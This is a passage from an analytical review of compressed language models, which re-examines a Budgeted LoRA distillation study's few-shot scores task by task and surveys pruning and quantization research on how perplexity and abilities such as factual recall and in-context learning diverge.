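| Training method | Training cost | Weights after training | Speed-up |
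|---|---|---|---|
| Full distillation | 1.00 | 51.3 million | 1.00× |
| LoRA distillation | 0.91 | 51.3 million | 1.00× |
| Budgeted LoRA, F = 0.4 | 0.59 | 29.5 million | 1.74× |
| Budgeted LoRA, F = 0.0 | 0.38 | 12.7 million | 4.05× |

Sabry and Belz report that the two budgeted versions have 53.9 and 80.2 per cent fewer parameters than the student during training, which has 64.0 million weights in these modules, counting both the dense and the low-rank matrices. A finished LoRA student has only 51.3 million, because its low-rank matrices can be merged into the dense ones. Relative to the finished student, the reductions are 43 and 75 per cent.

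The speed-ups match the ratios of the weight counts almost exactly, which suggests that they reflect the number of multiplications rather than measured running time. They also cover only the replaced matrices. Generating text involves other work, such as comparing positions in the attention heads and converting the final activation into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If the replaced matrices took 70 per cent of the running time, making them 4.05 times as fast would make the whole model 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/4.05), or about 2.1, times as fast. Sabry and Belz did not measure the speed of the whole model.

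The training costs are estimates too. Let D be the cost of one pass through the dense matrices and L the cost of one pass through the low-rank ones. Full distillation costs about 3D, for computing the outputs, sending the error signal back and working out the change to each weight. LoRA distillation skips the last step for the frozen matrices and costs 2D + 3L. Budgeted LoRA multiplies the 2D by the average share of the dense path that remains during training:

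0.1 · 1 + 0.2 · (1 + F)/2 + 0.7 · F = 0.2 + 0.8F.

With D at 51.3 million, L at 12.7 million and F = 0.0, the estimated compute is 58.6 million, or 0.38 of the 153.9 million for full distillation. The estimate counts partly reduced dense paths as savings, although ordinary hardware still does the whole multiplication by W until d reaches zero.

It also leaves out the teacher's computation, because several students can share it. A single pass through a teacher with a billion parameters takes about a billion multiplications per token, several times as many as training the student. If the teacher must run again for each student, training the F = 0.0 student takes only about 8 per cent less computation than training the fully distilled one. The most important savings are therefore in the finished model.

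These figures also show that LoRA distillation is an easy baseline to beat on the tasks. By this estimate, it takes 9 per cent less compute to train than full distillation and gives a model that is no faster. With the 1B teacher, its perplexity is 48 per cent higher and its composite score is less than a quarter as high. Its settings may not be the best either, since perplexity was still falling at rank 128, the highest rank Sabry and Belz tried.

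### The argument about structure

As the teacher grows, Budgeted LoRA's perplexity gets worse, as it does with LoRA distillation, but its composite score gets better, as it does with full distillation. Sabry and Belz infer that a student can retain higher-level behaviour without matching the teacher in perplexity, and that this depends instead on "maintaining the underlying computational structure". They suggest that abrupt or uniform compression can disrupt the organised mechanisms that in-context learning relies on, such as induction heads, while a gradually shrinking dense budget gives the student time to move the computation into its low-rank paths.

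The results support the negative half of this argument. Two students of the same design, trained on the same text with the same teacher, can have equal perplexity but different task scores, so something other than perplexity must affect the scores. Sabry and Belz also chose their settings by perplexity rather than by performance on the nineteen tasks, so they are less likely to have picked a version that happens to suit these tasks.

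The evidence that this something is preserved structure is much weaker. Ordinary LoRA keeps all the dense matrices the student inherited, including those of the attention heads, and adds small corrections. Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.0 deletes all 42 of these matrices and still scores higher with the two larger teachers. If the scores depended on keeping the original structure, ordinary LoRA should do better. The results fit better with the idea that inherited weights limit the student and that phasing them out lets it learn more from a strong teacher. This would also explain why Budgeted LoRA has no advantage with the 0.13B teacher, which can add little to what the student inherited. "Structure" could still be the right word for whatever organisation the student ends up with, but the student may have built that organisation anew rather than kept it.

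Sabry and Belz also conclude that some dense computation is necessary to preserve the structure behind in-context learning, because F = 0.4 scores higher than F = 0.0 with the larger teachers. But the differences are only 0.4 and 0.6 points, and the reported spreads are 0.6 to 0.7. The remaining dense matrices also appear to be all in the feed-forward layers, while the heads that researchers have linked to in-context learning are in the attention layers. Feed-forward layers may well help carry out a task once the heads have identified it. However, F = 0.4 leaves more than twice as many weights as F = 0.0, and the larger model's greater overall capacity could also explain its higher scores.

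The evidence that abrupt compression does harm comes from a comparison of three schedules that reports perplexity but not task accuracy. Since the main finding is that these two measures can diverge, a schedule's effect on perplexity is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. Running the three schedules on the nineteen tasks would have tested the claim more directly.

Above all, Sabry and Belz did not examine the internal workings of the students. In their earlier work, they measured induction scores and removed heads in the models that now serve as teachers. The same tests on the students could have shown whether a higher composite goes with stronger induction heads or greater dependence on them. Without such measurements, "computational structure" is a hypothesis about what causes the scores.

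They are more cautious about the scores themselves, which they interpret as relative retention and not as evidence that the students are competent. This caution is warranted because a composite of 5.6 means about one correct answer in eighteen, far fewer than a model would get by always copying the first word of a list. A rise from 2.7 to 5.6 may reflect a better grasp of the rules in the demonstrations, or only a greater tendency to give the right kind of answer.

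### Controls and remaining gaps

Differences in training data or in the quality of the starting model can't explain the gap in composite scores between LoRA distillation and Budgeted LoRA. The students start from the same weights and train on the same amount of the same corpus, with the same loss, optimiser and initial rank. Their perplexities come from the same 10 million held-out tokens, and their composite scores come from the same tasks.

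The tuning was less even, which could have slightly favoured Budgeted LoRA. Sabry and Belz chose most settings in short runs but tuned Budgeted LoRA's schedule in full-length ones, because short runs did not predict which schedule would work best. The reported spreads also leave out variation between training runs, which may not matter for a gap of 2.9 points but could matter for the smaller differences between the two budgets.

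The experiment also uses only one student size, close to the smallest in Yin and Steinhardt's head-removal experiments. In those experiments, the balance between function-vector heads and induction heads changed with scale. A larger student might have more few-shot ability to lose under LoRA distillation, or more spare capacity to keep it, so the gap could differ in size or direction.

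## What the retained accuracy consists of, task by task

With the 1B teacher, the LoRA-distilled student has a composite score of 2.7, and the Budgeted LoRA student at F = 0.4 has 5.6. The composite averages nineteen accuracies, so the gap could come from a small lead on every task or a large lead on a few. Sabry and Belz publish every student's accuracy on every task, so readers can check which. The sums, shares and floor corrections below are new calculations from their published averages.

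### Where the gap comes from

Across the nineteen tasks, the Budgeted LoRA student's accuracies add up to 56.0 points more than the LoRA student's. Dividing by 19 gives the 2.9-point gap between their composites. The table gives total accuracy within four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | LoRA, 1B teacher | F = 0.4, 1B teacher | Difference | Difference with 0.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five letter tasks | 7.7 | 44.7 | 37.0 (66%) | 19.8 (65%) |
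| Next and previous item | 2.1 | 14.8 | 12.7 (23%) | 2.4 (8%) |
| Ten list tasks | 28.1 | 31.6 | 3.5 (6%) | 6.3 (21%) |
| Capitalising a word, word length | 12.6 | 15.4 | 2.8 (5%) | 2.1 (7%) |
| **Total** | **50.5** | **106.5** | **56.0** | **30.6** |

The five tasks about a word's first or last letter make up about a quarter of the test and supply two thirds of the gap:

7.7 + 7.5 + 8.1 + 10.8 + 2.9 = 37.0.

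The list tasks make up more than half of the test but contribute very little to the gap between the two students. The Budgeted LoRA student leads by a total of 4.0 points on the six tasks that ask for the first, middle or last word, and trails by a total of 0.5 on the four alphabetical ones. Without the letter tasks, the two students would average 3.1 and 4.4, reducing the gap from 2.9 points to 1.4.

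Sabry and Belz write that the improvements are "not driven by a small subset of probes" but extend over selection, transformation and sequence tasks. They are right about the direction of the differences, since the Budgeted LoRA student is ahead on 14 of the 19 tasks with the 1B teacher and on 18 with the 0.5B teacher. But the differences vary widely in size. With the 1B teacher, the student's average lead on the twelve tasks that involve neither letters nor sequences is half a point.

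The paper's description better fits how each method's own results change as the teacher grows. Between the 0.13B and the 1B teacher, the LoRA student's total falls from 82.5 to 50.5, and the letter tasks lose 31.6 points, nearly the whole net fall of 32.0. The Budgeted LoRA student's total rises from 73.9 to 106.5, and its gains are broad: 11.3 points from lists, 10.2 from sequences, 8.3 from letters and 2.8 from the other two tasks.

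### Lost rules or a lost answer format

A student can fail a letter task because it has lost rule inference and cannot work out which letter to give, or because it has lost the answer format and does not give a single letter of the right case. The test is supposed to measure rule inference, but both losses lower accuracy. The published scores do not separate the two directly, though they contain several clues.

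The table compares the two students with the 0.13B model that supplied their layers and with the 1B teacher. The scores with shuffled answers come from Sabry and Belz's earlier control experiment.

| Letter task | Initial model | Initial model, answers shuffled | LoRA | F = 0.4 | 1B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, capital | 10.1 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 28.6 |
| Last letter, capital | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
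| First letter, lower case | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| Last letter, lower case | 11.1 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Next capital letter | 4.9 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **36.4** | **36.2** | **7.7** | **44.7** | **78.3** |

The two students differ most on giving the last letter of a word in lower case, where one scores 0.2 per cent and the other 11.0. A model that ignored the word and always gave the same common letter would score about 10.6 per cent, as estimated from five models with identical scores. The better student therefore does about as well as guessing. The other student would also have scored about 10 per cent if it had lost only the ability to find the last letter and still guessed a common one.

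The floors for the other letter tasks are less certain, but each must be at least 3.8 per cent. The task list in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) shows that the answers are single letters, so always giving the most common one would be right at least 1/26 of the time. The LoRA student scores 3.8 per cent or less on all five tasks. It could do so by always choosing a rare letter, but every prompt shows it ten correct answers, and imitating those would usually lead to a common letter.

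Among the students with the 0.5B teacher, Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.0 gives the correct last letter 7.5 per cent of the time when the answer is a capital and 0.2 per cent when it is in lower case. For first letters, the figures are 7.2 and 0.5. The two versions of each task differ only in case, so losing the rule should affect both. In Feucht and colleagues' examples, the inputs to the lower-case tasks are words in capitals, such as *OBSERVE*. A student that answered every task in capitals would produce this pattern.

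This student also shows that Budgeted LoRA does not always protect the format. Its failure on the two lower-case tasks affects the comparison of budgets. With the 0.5B teacher, F = 0.4 beats F = 0.0 by a total of 7.1 points across all nineteen tasks, gaining 13.0 on the two lower-case tasks and losing 5.9 on the other seventeen. So with this teacher, the advantage that Sabry and Belz attribute to keeping some dense computation depends on whether a student answers in lower case.

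The shuffled control also supports the format explanation. The initial model's accuracies on the letter tasks add up to 36.4 with correct demonstrations and 36.2 with shuffled ones, so it seems not to use the pairing between words and letters. If the LoRA student had kept the initial model's accuracy on these tasks, the gap would have been 8.3 points instead of 37.0. Most of those 8.3 points come from the task of giving the last letter as a capital, on which the Budgeted LoRA student outscores its teacher. Since this student is much weaker than the teacher overall, it may simply favour a more common letter.

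Some real ability could remain in the first-letter tasks. The teacher scores over 28 per cent on them, which is hard to explain by guessing, and the fully distilled student scores 27.1 per cent with capitals and 15.7 per cent in lower case. The Budgeted LoRA student scores 9.6 and 8.1 per cent. Without a count of the first letters in the test words, we can't tell how much of its score could come from always guessing the same letter.

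### Format errors in other models

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured format and task ability separately. They tested four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT, on nine classification datasets, with and without five demonstrations, and sorted every answer into one of three types. The first was an answer outside the allowed labels, such as "neutral" when the choice was between positive and negative. The second expressed an allowed label in wording the scoring program did not recognise. The third was a valid label, right or wrong.

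They then counted the answers that demonstrations had corrected, subtracted those that demonstrations had spoiled, and divided by the number of test items N. For labels outside the allowed set, for example, the contribution is

(answers that became valid and correct − correct answers that became invalid) / N.

Demonstrations helped mostly by getting the models to produce allowed labels in a recognised form. They did little to help the models choose between valid labels, and on some datasets they made the choice worse. Incorrect labels in the demonstrations made the models choose less accurately but hardly affected whether their answers were valid. This would explain how the initial model can keep its letter scores when the answers are shuffled, since ten wrongly paired letters still show that the answer should be a letter.

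Long and colleagues found that staying within the allowed labels tended to account for a larger share of the benefit as the number of classes grew. The letter tasks have up to 26 classes, so format could matter a great deal there. But Long and colleagues tested much larger models on familiar categories, and a six-layer student may fail for other reasons.

A compressed model can break the required format and still give the correct answer. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) tested damaged models by asking for answers in several forms. When a model had to write its answer twice, 83 per cent of the errors at an intermediate level of damage broke the required template, and 79 per cent of those still contained the correct answer. In function calling, where a model writes a command for other software, 68.4 per cent of the errors caused by damage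 were format failures. More than three quarters of these named the right function with the right arguments.

*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports a similar example in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. When asked to describe a web domain in another language, compressed versions of Qwen3-30B often began with the English word "This" and then continued in the requested language. Among answers that kept to the requested language, 94.4 per cent passed, close to the uncompressed model's 95.8 per cent.

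The function-style tasks require only a bare answer, though, and when the damaged models had to write only the answer, just 0.2 per cent of their errors broke the template. Damage also reduced accuracy more when the models wrote an answer than when they chose one from a list, even when only the content was scored. These results show that accuracy alone can greatly overstate the loss of an ability, particularly when the answer format is demanding, but they do not establish that the LoRA student's errors are format errors. In the function-style tasks, a student has to infer the format from the demonstrations alone, which may make the format easier to lose.

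### The case for rule inference

The sequence tasks are the best evidence that Budgeted LoRA kept more than a format. With the 1B teacher, its accuracy is 8.0 per cent on the next item and 6.8 on the previous one, compared with 0.6 and 1.5 for LoRA distillation. It even slightly outperforms the fully distilled student, which scores 7.8 and 5.3. The collection's sequences are days, months, letters of the alphabet and numbers, so the answers vary widely and a model that always gave the same one would get few right.

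A student could still reach these scores without knowing whether to go forwards or backwards. Suppose it recognises that *May* calls for a month and picks one of the twelve at random. It will be right one time in twelve for months, one in seven for days and one in 26 for letters. If each day, month and letter appears once as a query, the expected number of correct answers is one per category, and accuracy is

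(1 + 1 + 1) / (7 + 12 + 26) = 6.7 per cent.

This figure is close to both of the student's scores, although the number pairs would change it. The student has to use the query to recognise the category, so this is a more substantial ability than repeating a common letter, but it is not evidence that the student learned the direction from the demonstrations. Part of the advantage may again come from the letter format, because some of the answers are single letters.

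The task of choosing the first of three words provides weaker support. The Budgeted LoRA student scores 5.9 per cent and the LoRA student 3.0, with reported spreads of 0.4 and 0.6. The choice of demonstrations probably doesn't fully explain the difference, but both scores are far below the 33.3 per cent expected from copying one of the three words at random.

There is little sign that Budgeted LoRA passed on the 1B teacher's ability at the teacher's three best tasks, which are capitalising a word and choosing the first item from lists of three and five. Averaged over these tasks, the teacher scores 59.9 per cent, the fully distilled student 31.7, the Budgeted LoRA student 5.0 and the LoRA student 3.3.

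### Retention depends on the reference

Whether Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.4 retains more or less as the teacher grows depends on which model serves as the reference:

| Teacher | Student's composite | Share of initial model's score | Share of teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 3.9 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.5B | 4.4 | 83% | 46% |
| 1B | 5.6 | 106% | 28% |

The student's score rises as a share of the initial model's score but falls as a share of the teacher's. The first share measures what happened to the network that Sabry and Belz cut down, and the second measures how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired. With the 1B teacher, full distillation gives the student 62 per cent of the teacher's score and 234 per cent of the initial model's.

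The Budgeted LoRA student retains 106 per cent of the initial model's accuracy overall, but only 56 per cent on the three tasks at which the teacher is best. On those tasks the student averages 5.0 per cent and the initial model 9.0. The student loses 12.0 points in total across the three, but makes up for this by gaining 8.3 points on letters and 8.9 on sequences.

Ratios are especially uninformative when the reference scores close to its guessing floor, because it then has little or no measurable ability for the student to retain. On giving the last letter in lower case, the Budgeted LoRA student retains 11.0 / 11.1, or 99 per cent, of the initial model's score, but guessing alone would retain 10.6 / 11.1, or 95 per cent. Subtracting the floor before dividing does not help, because the remaining quantities are too small. The student retains 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 per cent, if the floor is 10.6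 and nothing if it is 11.0, and the available data are not enough to tell which floor is right.

### Correcting a score for guessing

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a correction that avoids dividing by a weak reference. If a is a model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer, the corrected score is

(a − b) / (1 − b).

Guessing at the floor gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For the last letter in lower case, with b = 0.106, the Budgeted LoRA student's score is

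(0.110 − 0.106) / (1 − 0.106) = 0.004,

and the LoRA student's is

(0.002 − 0.106) / (1 − 0.106) = −0.116.

The correction slightly widens the gap between the students, from 10.8 points to 12.1, because it subtracts the same floor from both scores and divides by a number smaller than 1. It also changes how the gap should be interpreted, because one student is now at zero and the other is below it. A student cannot have less than no ability to find a last letter, so a composite meant to measure ability should count a negative score as zero. The task would then add 0.4 points to the difference instead of 10.8. Setting negative scores to zero introduces some bias, since chance results above the floor still count while those below it do not, but the bias is small if the test has many items.

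The correction also needs the right floor. When the task is to choose a word from a list, a constant answer would almost never be correct, because the lists contain different words. The floor of 33.3 per cent applies only if a model at least copies a word from the list, which these students seldom do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* leaves accuracy uncorrected on tasks whose answers are whole sequences, because models that fail those tasks generally score near 0 rather than near the accuracy of a constant answer. For the list tasks, reporting how often a student gives any listed word and, when it does, how often that word is correct would be more informative.

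### Measurements that would separate the explanations

For letters, too, accuracy is the share of answers in the right format multiplied by the accuracy among those answers. If the LoRA student gave a lower-case letter only 2 per cent of the time and was right in 10.6 per cent of those cases, its accuracy would be 0.02 × 0.106, or about 0.2 per cent, which matches the published figure. The Budgeted LoRA student could be no better at finding the letter and still score 11 per cent if it always gave a lower-case letter. These format rates are hypothetical, but Sabry and Belz could calculate the real ones from the students' answers without training anything new. Ignoring case when scoring letters would be another simple check.

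An analysis of error types would show what the students write when they are wrong. A wrong letter in the right case suggests a problem with the rule or with spelling, while a capital letter or a whole word suggests a problem with the format. Because both students answer the same test words, researchers could adapt Long and colleagues' method to count how many of the Budgeted LoRA student's extra correct answers replace an invalid answer from the other student and how many replace a valid but wrong one.

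Sabry and Belz shuffled the answers for the uncompressed models but do not report shuffled-answer scores for the students. If the Budgeted LoRA student still scored about 5.6 with shuffled answers, its advantage would not depend on learning from the pairs. If its score fell clearly towards the LoRA student's, that would be evidence that the advantage does depend on the pairs. A stricter test from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* replaces familiar labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so a model cannot rely on a mapping learned in training. That test suits classification tasks better than capitalisation, but it could show whether a student can learn any new mapping.

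The scores also need better estimates of uncertainty, because three selections of demonstrations are far too few to measure the spread precisely. According to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the value measured in three runs. The Budgeted LoRA student's accuracy on previous items was 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the interval for its true standard deviation runs from about 1 to 12.6.

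The choice of test words adds further uncertainty. For a model that guesses correctly 10.6 per cent of the time, the score on a 200-word test has a standard error of √(0.106 × 0.894 / 200), or 2.2 percentage points. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show how much such variation matters when researchers pick the best of many results. They tried up to 200 sets of demonstrations on each of 16 tasks with six models quantized to 4 bits. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best set beat the expected score of one random guesser, but 56 of those results did not beat the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were sets. Sabry and Belz did not choose their prompts this way, but anyone who singles out the best few of nineteen tasks faces a similar problem.

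For a comparison between two students, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends analysing the difference on each test item. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so if both students tend to succeed on the same words, the comparison becomes more precise at no extra cost. Such intervals would probably leave the large letter differences standing and show that many of the list differences are too small to interpret.

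Intervals over test words still don't show how much the results would change if Sabry and Belz trained the students again. LoRA distillation loses nearly all its lower-case accuracy with both larger teachers, whereas Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.0 loses it with the 0.5B teacher but keeps it with the 1B teacher. Training each combination several times would show whether LoRA distillation is especially prone to this failure or whether it can happen by chance with any of these students.

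## Pruning and quantization studies: where perplexity and abilities part

Sabry and Belz found distilled students with equal perplexity but unequal few-shot scores. Perplexity and abilities also diverge under pruning and quantization, but often in the opposite direction. Pruned models tend to lose memorised facts while their perplexity has barely changed, but they tend to keep learning from the prompt even after their perplexity has clearly worsened.

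### Facts fail before in-context learning

Jin, Clement and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of these two abilities in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). They tested six base models, which are trained only to predict text. These were two sizes each of OPT and LLaMA, with 13 to 33 billion parameters, and two versions of Pythia with 12 billion. Their main pruning method was SparseGPT, which removes weights layer by layer and adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals.

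The experiments used three types of prompt to separate recall of facts from use of information in the prompt. A closed-book prompt contains no passage with the answer, so the model has to recall it from training. An open-book prompt includes such a passage. An overriding prompt includes a passage with a made-up answer that contradicts the real fact, and the model has to give the made-up answer.

They also tested learning from demonstrations. Each prompt has 32 demonstrations, each pairing four whole numbers between −10 and 10 with a label, followed by a new set of four numbers to classify. The rule behind the labels is a random linear boundary, a small two-layer neural network, or a decision tree with four possible labels. Every prompt has a new rule, so the model can't rely on recognising a rule from training, as it can with capitalisation.

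The table shows the largest share of weights that SparseGPT could remove while the average accuracy of the OPT and LLaMA models stayed within 5 per cent of its original level.

| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | passage or memory | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | passage or memory | 60% |
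| DisentQA, overriding | passage only | 70% |
| Linear boundary | demonstrations | 60% |
| Two-layer network | demonstrations | 60% |
| Decision tree | demonstrations | 70% |

Perplexity understates some losses of ability here and overstates others. With 40 per cent of the weights removed, closed-book TriviaQA is past its limit, but perplexity has risen by only 2 to 8 per cent, depending on the model. At 60 per cent, perplexity has risen by 12 to 52 per cent, while the linear task is still within its limit. At 70 per cent, the smaller LLaMA's perplexity has tripled, from 6.6 to 20.0, but average accuracy on decision trees has barely fallen.

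The order in which the abilities fail is better established than the exact limits. With Wanda, a simpler pruning method that does not adjust the remaining weights, the limits were 30 per cent for closed-book TriviaQA, 40 per cent for open-book TriviaQA and 50 per cent for the linear task. For the Pythia models, they were 20, 30 and 50 per cent, in the same order.

The 5 per cent criterion is also lenient when a model starts near chance. On a task with two labels, a model that originally scored 52.6 per cent would still pass if pruning reduced it to guessing. This may explain why the limit unexpectedly rose from 60 to 80 per cent when Jin and colleagues made the linear task harder by using eight numbers instead of four. A separate complication is that pruning improved the larger OPT model's accuracy on the overriding task by 9.7 per cent, perhaps because a model with weaker memories has less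 to override.

The same pattern appears without pruning. On closed-book questions, OPT's separately trained 13-billion-parameter model is more than 5 per cent less accurate than the 30-billion one, while on open-book questions even the 6.7-billion model stays within 5 per cent of the 30-billion one. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed for facts grows with the number of facts, whereas one small set of weights may serve many in-context tasks. They did not test this, but it fits Todd and colleagues' finding that the same ten heads in GPT-J contribute to many tasks.

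A compressed model can therefore have a high in-context score despite a serious loss of knowledge. The nineteen function-style tasks largely avoid memorised facts, so a retained composite score does not show whether this loss has occurred.

### LLM-KICK and later tests

In the same year, Jaiswal and colleagues combined existing tests into LLM-KICK, a benchmark for compressed models, and applied it to the Vicuna chat models. They also accepted a loss of up to 5 per cent. On FreebaseQA, which asks for facts without supplying a passage, the pruned models stayed within this limit only up to 20 or 25 per cent sparsity and then failed badly. Perplexity did not change significantly until 45 to 60 per cent sparsity. N:M pruning, which imposes a regular pattern of zeros, reduced accuracy by half or more. Even 8-bit quantization, usually considered safe, reduced it by about 8 to 10 per cent.

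The models did much better when the prompt contained documents with the answer. On open-book trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed within the limit up to about 40 per cent sparsity, and the 13-billion-parameter model up to about 50 per cent. Summaries of news stories also held up well, as judged by GPT-4, although quality fell faster for longer stories. In open-ended conversation, where the models had to draw on their own knowledge, they again stayed within the limit only up to about 25 per cent sparsity.

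Newer models still lose facts in this way. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, repeated the FreebaseQA test on Qwen3-8B with about 43 per cent of its weights removed. Accuracy fell by half, from 50.6 to 25.2 per cent, with their method, in which another language model decides how much to prune each layer. It fell to 1.3 per cent with a fixed 4:8 pattern. The fixed-pattern pruning removed the smallest weights, which is a crude criterion, so the comparison probably overstates their method's advantage.

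Later work also limits the claim that pruned models can still use the prompt. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) tests four models that turn requests into commands for household devices. Dense models tolerated only a little pruning before their performance dropped sharply, even with further training afterwards, while mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more. The models lost the context-dependent details of a command before its general intent. A pruned model may therefore still copy an answer from a passage but fail a task that requires getting several details right.

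### Answers longer than a word

When researchers measure perplexity, the model reads the real text up to each token, whatever it predicted before. When it generates text, it reads its own output, so one mistake can lead to others. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with a random half of its expert subnetworks removed. Its perplexity on unseen code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell by 57.9 percentage points because its output became repetitive. *CompressionBench* (2026) also reports pruned models that wrote repeated or truncated programs.

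*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that heavily pruned models often couldn't produce answers that they could still pick from a list, although smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise them too. The function-style tasks are stricter than multiple choice because the model must produce the answer. But the scoring probably covers only the first token, in which case a model that gave the right word and then repeated it endlessly would still get full marks.

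Financial questions show in more detail what perplexity can and can't rank. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B in six ways and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table also gives the average loss, in percentage points, on five classification tasks and four question-answering tasks, most of which require calculation.

| Method | Perplexity | Classification loss | Numerical loss |
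|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Simple rounding, 4-bit | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, half pruned | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, 4:8 pattern | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks all six methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions, only GPTQ is out of order. It has better perplexity than AWQ but loses 3.8 points more. Perplexity also clearly separates quantization from pruning, so it is a reasonable guide to large differences here but a poor guide to small ones. GPTQ's perplexity may also look better than it should, because the method adjusted the weights using text from the same Wikipedia collection as the perplexity test.

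The numerical losses partly reflect how the models were tested. For classification, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible labels, so a model could not lose points for bad formatting. For the numerical questions, it had to write out its reasoning and stop within 2,048 tokens. The uncompressed models typically hit that limit on fewer than 4 per cent of questions, but the most damaged pruned model did so on about 45 per cent, usually with repetitive or aimless reasoning. Most of these questions supply the relevant figures in the prompt, so the result also shows that a pruned model can fail to use information it has been given.

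SparseGPT and Wanda both use a sample of text to select which weights to remove. When Ye and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia sample with examples of the financial tasks, the model pruned with SparseGPT regained 8.6 of the 18.3 points it had lost on numerical questions, and the one pruned with Wanda regained 8.1 of 40.8. The choice of text partly determines which abilities the pruned model keeps. Model size also matters, as Wanda lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score by only 11.4 points.

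### Two ways quantization fails

Small and large losses from quantization may also differ in kind. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested factual recall in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 2,116 of the 7,777 facts it had got right at full precision, or 27 per cent. The other three models lost about 12 per cent. The correct answer usually remained among the model's top five predictions. With 2-bit weights, accuracy fell to zero, the correct answer dropped to a rank in the thousands, and the models produced common words such as *the*.

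Zhou and colleagues copied activations from the full-precision model into the quantized one to test whether the damaged models could still process good information. In the 4-bit model, restoring the activation at the end of the subject's name in an early layer did much to bring back the right answer. The later layers therefore still worked but had received a degraded signal. The same repair had no such effect in the 2-bit model.

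The 4-bit damage was also easier to reverse. Keeping the first two layers of Llama at 8 bits recovered 68 per cent of the lost facts, and amplifying the output of the model's most confident layer raised this to 75 per cent. These figures cover only facts that the 4-bit model had lost, so they don't show whether the repair made it lose others. With 2-bit weights in the first two layers and full precision in the other thirty, Llama kept only 42 per cent of the facts that had survived 4-bit quantization. Repairs without training did not help, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a model needs retraining.

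A wrong answer can therefore come from a weakened signal or from a computation that no longer works. Top-three accuracy, which Sabry and Belz also measured for their uncompressed models, would help distinguish these causes, because a correct answer that has slipped to second place still counts. Zhou and colleagues tested only weight quantization and mainly factual recall. An earlier study that Ye and colleagues cite found a similar threshold for in-context learning, which largely survived at 4 bits and deteriorated sharply at 2 bits. Comparing internal circuits could show whether the parts that support in-context learning fail in the same two ways.

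### Better perplexity with fewer heads

Compression can improve perplexity while nearly eliminating a behaviour. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) attached a switch to each attention head in GPT-2-XL and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. This removed 729 of the 1,200 heads and improved perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16 on other text from the same collection.

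They then gave the model the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised from its training data. Before pruning, it continued 5,540 of them word for word for another 32 tokens. After pruning, it continued 473, a fall of 91.5 per cent. Removing the same number of heads at random suppressed memorisation slightly more, but it also raised perplexity to 146.8, which means the model had become poor at predicting text in general.

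Less memorisation is an advantage for privacy or copyright. But Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the improvement in perplexity on text that resembles the text they used to select the heads, so the pruned model may have become specialised in Wikipedia articles. They did not test few-shot tasks. Pruning 61 per cent of the heads could have removed many of the model's function-vector heads, and its perplexity does not rule this out.

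### Why perplexity works across different models

Perplexity has a much better record for comparing models that different organisations trained in different ways. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. "Compression" in their title refers to text, not to models. A language model can serve as a program for shrinking text files, and the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. They measured

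bits per character = (total loss on the text, in bits) / (number of characters),

which is perplexity in another form. A perplexity of 8 means an average loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token, so with four characters per token the model needs 0.75 bits per character. This measure allows fair comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently.

Average benchmark scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas, and scores typically deviated from the line by 3.1 points. The relation was weaker when the text did not match the task, for example when the researchers used code to predict general knowledge. The finding covers only well-trained base models, not models as weak as the distilled students.

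This relation doesn't contradict the pruning results. Independently trained models differ mainly in how much they have learned overall, which depends on their size, data and computation. A model with more of these usually predicts text better, knows more facts, writes better programs and solves more problems, so a single measure of text prediction can indicate many abilities. Compressed versions of one model share the same training, but compression damages some parts of the model more than others. Its abilities may therefore not decline together, and in Jin and colleagues' experiments they did not.

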